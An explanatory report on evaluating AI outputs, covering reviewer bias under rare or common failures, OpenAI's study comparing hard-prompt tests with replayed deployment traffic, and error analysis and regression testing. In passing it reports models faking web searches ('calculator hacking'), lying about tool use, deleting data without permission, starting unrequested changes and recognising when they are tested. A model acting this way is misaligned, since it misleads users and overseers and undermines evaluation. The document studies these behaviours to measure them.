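A text selected for difficulty may be hard only for machines. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) went beyond selecting texts and used software to write ones that Google's Gemini 2.5 would translate badly. Professional translators also found these texts hard, and their translations scored about the same as Gemini's overall, so most of the difficulty was evidently in the texts themselves. The hardest ones, which the software wrote without starting from a real text, may be too contrived for some uses.

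In 2025 the organisers also used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would judge, usually about 18 for each language pair. The metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. If the organisers had selected texts by their consistency with those metrics, they would probably have favoured the same system again.

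For the 2026 round, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would judge every system, with none removed automatically beforehand. WMT (2026) allowed an exception for obviously broken systems and planned to allocate the judgements by *dynamic sampling*, which generally means using the results so far to decide what to judge next. It also planned a "contrastive" evaluation, which usually means judging rival outputs side by side. This lets annotators see where two translations differ, but someone still has to choose which texts they compare.

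## How reviewers judge when most of what they see is bad

The choice of texts also affects how reviewers judge them. A reviewer who has just read ten garbled translations may be generous to a clumsy one that they might have marked down after ten good ones. A failure-focused sample can therefore differ from a random one in the standard reviewers apply as well as in the outputs it contains.

### Stretching the scale

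People tend to use a whole rating scale, however good or bad the items are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this tendency in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers, which listeners had earlier rated together from 1 to 5. They then took the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources and had new listeners rate each group separately.

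The smallest group had six synthesisers and five human speakers. None of their recordings had received a 1 in the original test, but the new listeners gave many of them that score. The lowest-ranked synthesiser's score fell by 1.28 points, while no source gained more than 0.15 points in any of the new tests. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

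Differences within the group also became easier to detect. The original test found significant differences in only 2 of the 55 pairs in the top 11, and the new one found them in 25. Extra ratings can't explain all of this, because the test of 93 sources found 11 such pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per source as the original test.

Cooper and Yamagishi studied only the upper end of the scale, and only speech. If people rating text behave similarly at the lower end, a translation that would get a 2 among mostly good translations might get a 3 in a batch of terrible ones. A team that has reviewers rate only each system's worst 5 per cent would then get a higher expected shortfall than if the reviewers had rated the same outputs within a random sample. The team could still compare the two systems' worst outputs if reviewers saw them in one batch, but it should not compare those scores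 with scores from a random sample.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners and sentences, so the decline alone proves little. But Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners may have rated Tacotron 2 lower because the systems tested alongside it had improved.

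### When failures become rare

Pass-or-fail judgements have this problem too, because people can change what they count as a failure. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer. It was smaller, but didn't disappear, when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent.

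In another of their experiments, students acting as an ethics board read 240 short research proposals and approved or rejected each one. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it cures itching. This task is fairly close to judging whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, but Levari and colleagues did not test judgements of writing quality or accuracy.

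If reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, they will underestimate improvement. Suppose a system's true failure rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and reviewers who used to judge every output correctly begin to reject 3 per cent of the good ones. They will report a failure rate of about 7.9 per cent, so more than half of the improvement disappears. A batch with many failures could have the opposite effect. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. Reviewers who see many serious failures may likewise let minor ones pass.

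Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a mock baggage-screening task, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50 to 1 per cent.

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers. They raised more false alarms in that session (27 against 20 per cent), but the difference was not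 statistically significant. The second session was obviously an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, though if anything one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

People seem to miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

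### Widening a category or missing a target

Feedback partly explains why rarity has opposite effects in these experiments. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without telling people after each answer whether they were right. When blue dots became rare, people who received feedback called fewer dots blue, while people who didn't called more of them blue. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, whereas those without it may notice only that they keep answering "no" and start to doubt themselves.

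Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such feedback, because the team usually has no other source for the right answer. So there is a plausible risk that their standards will widen on questions of degree, such as whether a reply is rude or a summary is too vague. When reviewers have to search for something, such as one wrong figure in a long report, missed failures are probably the bigger risk. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback made the rise in threshold larger, but people searching for rare targets often become more reluctant to report them even without feedback. Neither pattern has been tested in reviewers of AI-written text.

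A simple formula shows how these errors affect a comparison. If a share p of outputs are failures, and reviewers miss a share m of the failures and wrongly reject a share f of the good outputs, the share they mark as failures is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

False alarms matter most in a random sample, because most of its outputs are good. If m and f are the same for both systems, the measured gap between systems A and B is

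(p_A − p_B)(1 − m − f)

Reviewers' errors make the gap between the two systems' failure rates look smaller but don't reverse it, as long as the share of failures they miss (m) and the share of good outputs they reject (f) add up to less than 1. If the systems fail 5 and 4 per cent of the time, and reviewers miss 30 per cent of failures and reject 3 per cent of good outputs, the expected gap in the reviewers' results is 0.67 percentage points instead of 1.

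This protection disappears if reviewers see the two systems' outputs in different batches. Suppose each system has made 100 errors. Reviewers see A's errors in a batch with many failures and B's scattered through ordinary outputs, and they miss errors at the same rates as the radiologists. They will find 88 of A's errors and 70 of B's, so B will look better although the systems are equally bad. Even in a shared batch, B will have an advantage if its errors are harder to spot.

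### Disagreement on hard cases

Failure-focused samples also tend to contain cases on which people disagree. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, five people labelled each test example, and the makers kept it only if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues found that filtering examples changed how models ranked, and that when they filtered with stronger models, the remaining examples had lower agreement. The examples removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. These examples are pairs of short sentences, so the result may not apply directly to long chatbot answers, where reviewers have more to disagree about.

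Phang and colleagues could not tell why people disagreed. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different responses:

- A *difficult* case has a right answer, but careful people can easily get it wrong. Experts, or the same reviewers with more time, should mostly agree on the answer.
- An *ambiguous* case has more than one reasonable verdict under the instructions. One reviewer may penalise a chatbot for refusing a borderline request while another praises it. More time won't settle this, so the team has to clarify the instructions or report the split.
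- A *mislabelled* case has a wrong verdict on record. Fresh reviewers will tend to agree with each other and disagree with the record.

A team can tell these apart by sending disputed cases to new reviewers who haven't seen the earlier verdicts, and by asking experts to examine some of the cases.

A majority vote can hide ambiguity. If 60 per cent of all possible reviewers would pass an output, a panel of five will reject it about 32 per cent of the time, and a panel of 15 about 21 per cent. For ambiguous cases, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and testing whether models can predict the whole distribution of human answers.

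Adding reviewers can make a verdict less reliable if each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). That is about 90 per cent when q is 0.8, but only about 35 per cent when q is 0.4.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes missed even more, and the miss rate rose as the panel grew from one person to seven.

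Extra reviewers are therefore most useful when a typical reviewer is right more often than wrong. They are worth paying for mainly when the team has to decide what to do about a particular failure.

### Mixing and hiding

The simplest precaution is to shuffle random and failure-focused outputs from both systems into one batch, so that reviewers judge both samples against the same background. The team can record where each output came from and calculate the results separately. If a team combines 150 random outputs, 5 per cent of which are failures, with 150 failure-focused outputs, 67 per cent of which are failures, reviewers will see about 36 per cent failures overall. That is far more than they would see in a purely random review, so the scores for the random outputs may not match those from an earlier review of random outputs alone. A team that wants to follow scores over time should keep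 the mix the same in each review.

Shuffling the two samples together is better than showing one after the other, because reviewers carry their standards from one to the next. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that, in a study of skin lesions, people who had judged a block with few targets and received feedback were more reluctant to report targets in the next block.

Reviewers also shouldn't know which system produced an output or whether the team suspected it of being bad. Knowing the system invites favouritism, and knowing that an output is suspect changes what reviewers expect, which can shift their standards. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more of the rare targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. Even without labels, reviewers may recognise a system by its style, and they will notice if nearly everything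 they read is bad. Careful concealment is possible, though. In the study by Evans and colleagues, none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as out of place.

Teams can also add outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Epping and colleagues tested this on a commercial platform, where 290 people classified images of blood cells for prize money. About a third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Only 20 per cent of the other images showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous cells in the images with feedback was 50 per cent rather than 20, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

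Epping and colleagues also asked some people for the probability that a cell was cancerous. They corrected each person's answers using the images with known answers, then averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average. Both corrections have the form

ln(r/(1 − r)) = α ln(s/(1 − s)) + β

where s is the original probability, r is the corrected one, and the known images determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, for example, a probability of 0.35 becomes 0.59, and a cell that would have passed as healthy counts as cancerous. Even when only 20 per cent of the known images were cancerous, this procedure missed only about 9 per cent of cancerous cells, compared with 28 per cent when nine people simply voted yes or no. False alarms were about 3 per cent. A team could try the same with AI outputs, but it would first need a set of outputs whose verdicts it trusts.

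Planting known failures in a batch may help reviewers find only similar failures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among other letters. Adding displays with known targets helped students find more of the rare letters, but when every added target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. By the same logic, planting invented quotations may not help reviewers notice wrong dosages. Planting failures may also be no better than using a second reader, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found when it compared inserted test cases with double screening.

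*Anchor items* are fixed examples that reviewers see in every batch. They reduce scale stretching but don't eliminate it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a listening test in which scores changed with the quality of the other samples even though the anchors stayed the same. Anchors are still useful for detecting a shift, because a team can check whether the same 20 outputs score higher in one batch than in another. But the team can't correct for the shift by subtracting that difference from every score, because in the speech tests, scores fell most for the weakest sources in a group and hardly changed for the strongest.

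Side-by-side judgement avoids most of this, because reviewers only have to say which of two outputs is better. A generous or harsh mood affects how a reviewer judges both outputs, so it shouldn't change the winner much. But a preference doesn't show whether the better output is any good. In a batch with many failures, the preferred output may just be the less harmful of two dangerous answers. Reviewers should also say whether each output is acceptable, and the team still needs a mixed batch and a consistent standard for that judgement.

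## A test of hard prompts against ordinary traffic

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests the model on Challenging Prompts, a set of hard cases from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined whether a new model that fails on fewer of these prompts than the old one also misbehaves less in everyday use. They checked this against the responses ChatGPT users received after several releases. They also tested an alternative they had developed at OpenAI, based on a random sample of conversations.

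### Replaying real conversations

The alternative, *deployment simulation*, works as follows:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
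4. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the sample represents only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

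No people judged the outputs. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so any failure it always misses is absent from both. The study is therefore a good test of how to choose conversations, but it gives little evidence about whether the grader was right.

### Which way the rates moved

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, all nine of them disallowed content. With three changes of model, that gives 27 chances to predict whether a kind of failure would become more or less common.

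| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the hard set on the large changes, which matter most, and no better on the small ones. However, three of the hard set's six misses among the large changes were in one category, extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the hard set could not show any change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 large changes and the hard set on 7. Across changes of all sizes, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 and the hard set on 16.

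The extremism result is still a fair criticism of the hard set, because extremist content became more common in ordinary use and a team that relied on a perfect score would have missed the increase. But the rates in ordinary use were very low and may be based on only a few flagged responses. The following figures show the share of hard prompts on which each model failed, and its failures per 100,000 responses in ordinary use. "Violent wrongdoing" means helping with requests that concern violent harm or related crimes.

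| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, hard prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extremism, ordinary use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, hard prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing, ordinary use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate, hard prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate, ordinary use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

For violent wrongdoing, the hard set's results moved in the opposite direction from the real rate at every release, which is worse than a tie. For hate, they moved in the same direction as the real rate all three times.

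### How far they moved

Even when the hard prompts gave the right direction of change, they could greatly overstate or understate its size. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hate failures fell by 87 per cent on the hard prompts but by only 53 per cent in use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, they rose by about a third on the hard prompts but more than tripled in use.

Scores on the hard set can also change when the prompts do not. Williams and colleagues used figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), but seven weeks later OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the older models. On the new figures, hate failures fell by 62 per cent, from 19.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 7.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, which is much closer to the real drop. But GPT-5.4's 5.7 per cent then looks like an improvement on GPT-5.2, although the real rate more than doubled. OpenAI explains that it tests the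 latest versions of its older models and that results vary somewhat between runs. A team should therefore rerun the old and new systems together instead of comparing a new score with a published one.

The study does not isolate why the hard set predicted poorly. There are several plausible reasons:

- The prompts came from earlier models' failures, so regression to the mean and those models' particular weaknesses could both flatter a newer model.
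- The hard prompts may contain a different mix of requests from ordinary traffic. A model can improve on the requests in the set and get worse on others in the same category.
- Developers may train a model on material similar to the test. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.4 card that two of its tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, came from the same data as its training examples.
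- The simulation used a very large sample. A random sample of a few hundred conversations would have contained almost no failures and predicted nothing.

The last point limits what the comparison shows about human review. Random conversations predicted better than hard prompts when OpenAI could replay hundreds of thousands of them, but the study did not compare the two methods using equal numbers of prompts.

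### Forecasting the rate itself

A failure rate on hard prompts is not a forecast for ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21 per cent of the harassment prompts and on about 0.06 per cent of ordinary responses, a difference of more than 300 times. To convert one into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a formula to past models:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on the hard prompts and q is the rate in ordinary use. The estimates of α and β for each category come from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the forecasts for GPT-5.4 combine them with its score on the hard prompts. With only three models to estimate two unknowns, these forecasts are unlikely to be very precise. The table compares them with the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and with GPT-5.2's real rates, all per 100,000 responses.

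| | Real rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
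| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the hard set's in six of the nine categories. The hard set's largest relative errors were in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had not failed on any prompt. Its forecast was about 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 times too low for extremism. In five of the nine categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate than forecasting from the hard prompts.

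Williams and colleagues had publicly registered their hypotheses and forecasts on 6 March, before the release. With those forecasts, the simulation's advantage over the hard set was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error that had weakened the hard set's forecasts. The final result (p = 0.047) is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but they say the late correction means it should not count as confirmatory.

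The main hypothesis of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) failed. Over all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), although they were closer in 11 categories. The paper's summary stresses the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and the simulation was closer in eight of those. This selection favours the simulation because it leaves out the categories in which assuming no change works well, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

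The headline correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any sensible guess will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is also about the same for both methods, a factor of roughly 1.5, too high or too low.

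The simulation is more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring every rate. A forecast that assumes no change cannot give such a warning.

### Surprises and rare failures

The simulation's largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

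To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the artificial environment. The environment turned out to be the main source of error. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been perfect. They suspect that their software for generating responses differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say that they have since fixed this.

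Random conversations can also reveal new kinds of failure, as calculator hacking shows. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, so someone building a hard-case set from older models' failures would have had no reason to include it. The researchers later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on a simulation of GPT-5.1, and the search found calculator hacking. That is encouraging, but it is one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew was there.

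Even hundreds of thousands of conversations are too few to catch rarer failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could be 95 per cent sure of catching them all only if each kind occurred about 20 times on average, or in one response in 35,000 (0.00286 per cent). They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, but this doesn't rule out anything rarer. Such cases still require hard prompts and deliberate attacks, unless a team oversamples likely failures and corrects for the oversampling.

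Most outside researchers cannot access recent ChatGPT conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9 per cent of cases, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. An old random sample of real conversations is therefore still informative, though less so than a recent one.

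### Whether the models could tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of each group of conventional tests as tests; these included programming tasks, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to elicit deception.

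This comparison did not include Challenging Prompts. The prompts in that set come from real conversations, so a model might well take them for ordinary use too. The study provides no evidence that awareness of being tested caused the hard set's poor forecasts.

Replaying real traffic may also become less convincing as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the models suspected a test. It found such signs in 9.6 per cent of attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 2.8 per cent of attempts by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

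### Both kinds of result in system cards

OpenAI began publishing the two kinds of result side by side in March 2026. It described the replayed conversations as a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card and used them mainly to check that nothing had become much worse.

The GPT-5.5 card shows why a team should read the failures behind a score. On the hard prompts, hate failures rose from 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 13.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated this apparent regression and found that the score was due to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation. The same card records the first extremism failures on the hard prompts, at 7.5 per cent, after four models had none, so a category with no failures can still contain prompts that a later model fails.

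On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's improvement was much larger when OpenAI counted individual claims than when it counted whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether a model repeats the specific error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors of any kind than GPT-5.5, but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. The new measure can show whether known mistakes persist, but it is a poor guide to overall accuracy because a model can avoid the reported error and make a different one. Even the model that made the original mistake would probably not repeat it every time.

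OpenAI also improved the method of comparison for the GPT-5.6 card. It replayed the same pool of GPT-5.5 conversations with both models, rather than comparing a simulation of the new model with real traffic from the old one, so any distortion that affects both equally largely cancels out. The forecasts showed two statistically significant changes in disallowed content, a 40 per cent rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40 per cent in bad responses on mental health. On the hard prompts, gore stood out instead. OpenAI accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing many categories, so one of the two changes in the forecasts could easily be due to chance.

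Forecasts from different cards are hard to compare. OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no significant difference when it replayed the same traffic with both models. Most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in the measurement. OpenAI says these changes also prevented it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release, although allowing such checks is supposed to be one of the method's main advantages.

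For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again reported results on hard prompts and user-flagged conversations, but the only traffic it replayed came from its own staff's coding tasks. Across 54,218 tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for customers, who use the models for other things.

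### What human reviewers can use

Human reviewers cannot replace the grading model in these experiments. At GPT-5.4's real rate of harassment, 300 random responses would contain 0.2 failures on average, while 300 responses to the hard prompts would contain about 63. To see 63 failures in ordinary traffic, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 responses. Even very careful reviewers would struggle to measure the rate, because if they wrongly rejected one good response in 1,000, these errors would outnumber the real failures.

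Human reviewers are much more useful for checking what an automatic grader has flagged. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-5.5, the monitor flagged slightly more misbehaviour than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI used human review to help sort the flagged attempts into recurring patterns, and traced much of the difference to specific behaviours. For example, GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, or to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Developers can act on these findings, which a single failure rate would not have shown.

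In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported both expert judgements of hard cases and an estimate for ordinary traffic. Mental-health experts reviewed 677 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 per cent fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. For actual traffic involving such conversations, OpenAI estimated that the update had reduced undesirable responses by 65 per cent. That estimate is relative to ChatGPT's behaviour just before the update, not to GPT-4o, so the two figures don't show that the hard cases understated the improvement. To compare the two samples, OpenAI would have needed the same pair of models and the same standard of judgement in both.

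## Failure review in development and regression testing

Developers need a set of failures to improve a system, even though that set may predict ordinary behaviour poorly. In a typical release cycle, they read the failures, sort them by type, fix what they can and store some of the cases. They then rerun the stored cases on each new version before deciding whether to release it.

### Reading and sorting failures

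*Error analysis* means reading a system's outputs, noting what is wrong and grouping the notes into kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure that they teach to engineers:

1. The team collects *traces*. A trace is the full record of one user session, including any tools the system used.
2. Someone who knows the product well reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on anything wrong. If one mistake led to others, the reader notes the first.
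3. The team groups similar notes into named kinds of failure and counts each kind.
4. An AI agent searches the other traces, in a pool of about 100, for likely examples of the same failures. The reader accepts or rejects each suggestion, and continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds.

The reader works alone at first because an agent's early guesses can bias a person's judgement (Husain and Shankar, 2026, *How many examples do I need for an eval?*). *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) similarly warns against writing a scoring guide before looking at any data, because a reader with a checklist may overlook problems that aren't on it. For example, a shopping assistant might tell a customer that an order has shipped but give no tracking link. The reader should note the missing link even if the assistant cannot fetch one.

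The stopping rule is practical, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. If 30 random traces in a row reveal nothing new, unseen kinds of failure could together still affect almost 10 per cent of sessions. The counts can help the team decide what to fix first, but they are not failure rates, because the team chose a varied pool and then searched it for failures.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, suggest exploring widely at first and relying more on targeted methods as a team learns where its system fails. Because a targeted method, such as a classifier that flags likely failures, favours problems it can already detect, they recommend keeping some random traces in every batch.

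Teams also need to read outputs when the scores look good. Allaway (2026), in *Error Analysis, a.k.a. actually looking at our output*, observes that people often do more error analysis when their results are worse, but says they needn't. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before reporting the result, Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model habitually added a row limit to its database queries, which cast doubt on the apparent gain.

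### Turning a failure into a test case

Some failures need only a quick fix, such as adding a missing instruction to the prompt. Others may return, so the team stores them as test cases. Each needs an input and a clear standard for success. Anthropic suggests two experts should independently reach the same verdict on it, and recommends keeping a reference solution to prove the task is possible.

A team should also store cases in which the opposite behaviour is right. Suppose an assistant often answers from memory when it should search the web. If the team stores only those failures, a new version that searches for everything will pass every case. Anthropic's web-search tests included questions that call for a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

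One successful rerun is weak evidence of a fix, because the old system might have passed too. If the old system failed on the prompt half the time, it would still pass five times in a row about 3 per cent of the time. For a failure that appears in one run in ten, the team needs 29 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Stored cases usually begin in a capability suite, where the system still fails many of them. Anthropic describes capability tests as "graduating" to a regression suite once the system passes them reliably. Husain and Shankar say that a repeatable set often grows to 100 cases or more, covering important uses as well as confirmed failures. Claude Academy's *continuous evals in ci* recommends turning every incident in a live product into a permanent regression test, written by the team responsible for the incident.

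*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the test suite whenever the team changes the model, the prompt templates, how the system ranks retrieved documents, or much of the document collection. *ReCatcher* (2025) tests code-writing models for regressions after further training and after merging with another model. If a provider updates a model without warning, a product can get worse even though its developers changed nothing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore advises teams to keep to a fixed model version where they can, so that they control when it changes.

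### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a prompt that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. System B has 300 of them in the worked example. Some researchers divide the number of flips by the number of test items, which gives 3.0 per cent for B. Others divide by the number of items that the old system got right, which gives 3.2 per cent. The two rates differ much more when the old system is often wrong.

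In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed that flips occur even when the design stays the same. They compared two copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting values. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent of the images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would cause flips on about 5.2 per cent of images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says that flips are most likely when a classifier gains new categories.

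*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same thing with BERT, an early language model. Retraining it with a new random seed changed accuracy by less than a point on each of four tasks, but caused flips on 2.3 to 4.2 per cent of items. On one task, a larger version of BERT was 0.35 points more accurate but had flips on 2.82 per cent of items, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that, on tasks whose output is a structure instead of a single label, up to three in ten of the updated model's errors were regressions.

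Flips also occur when more recent language models are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured them in five updates within model families. The table gives their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

| Test | Old model correct | Negative flips | Flip rate | Accuracy gain |
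|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | 2.1 points |
| GPQA (science) | 147 | 61 | 41.5% | 4.5 points |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | 3.1 points |
| MATH (harder maths) | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% | 7.5 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 125 | 15 | 12.0% | 1.2 points |
| MBPP (programming) | 296 | 40 | 13.5% | 2.8 points |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 lost 365 correct answers and must have gained about 430 others to finish 2.1 points ahead. These are small models, and they had to choose an option without reasoning first on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so many of the lost answers were probably near-guesses. Leading models today are far more accurate, so their flip rates may be much lower.

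*MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60 per cent in some older updates, and more flips when an update brought a smaller gain in accuracy. A team should therefore be especially careful with an update that barely improves the average.

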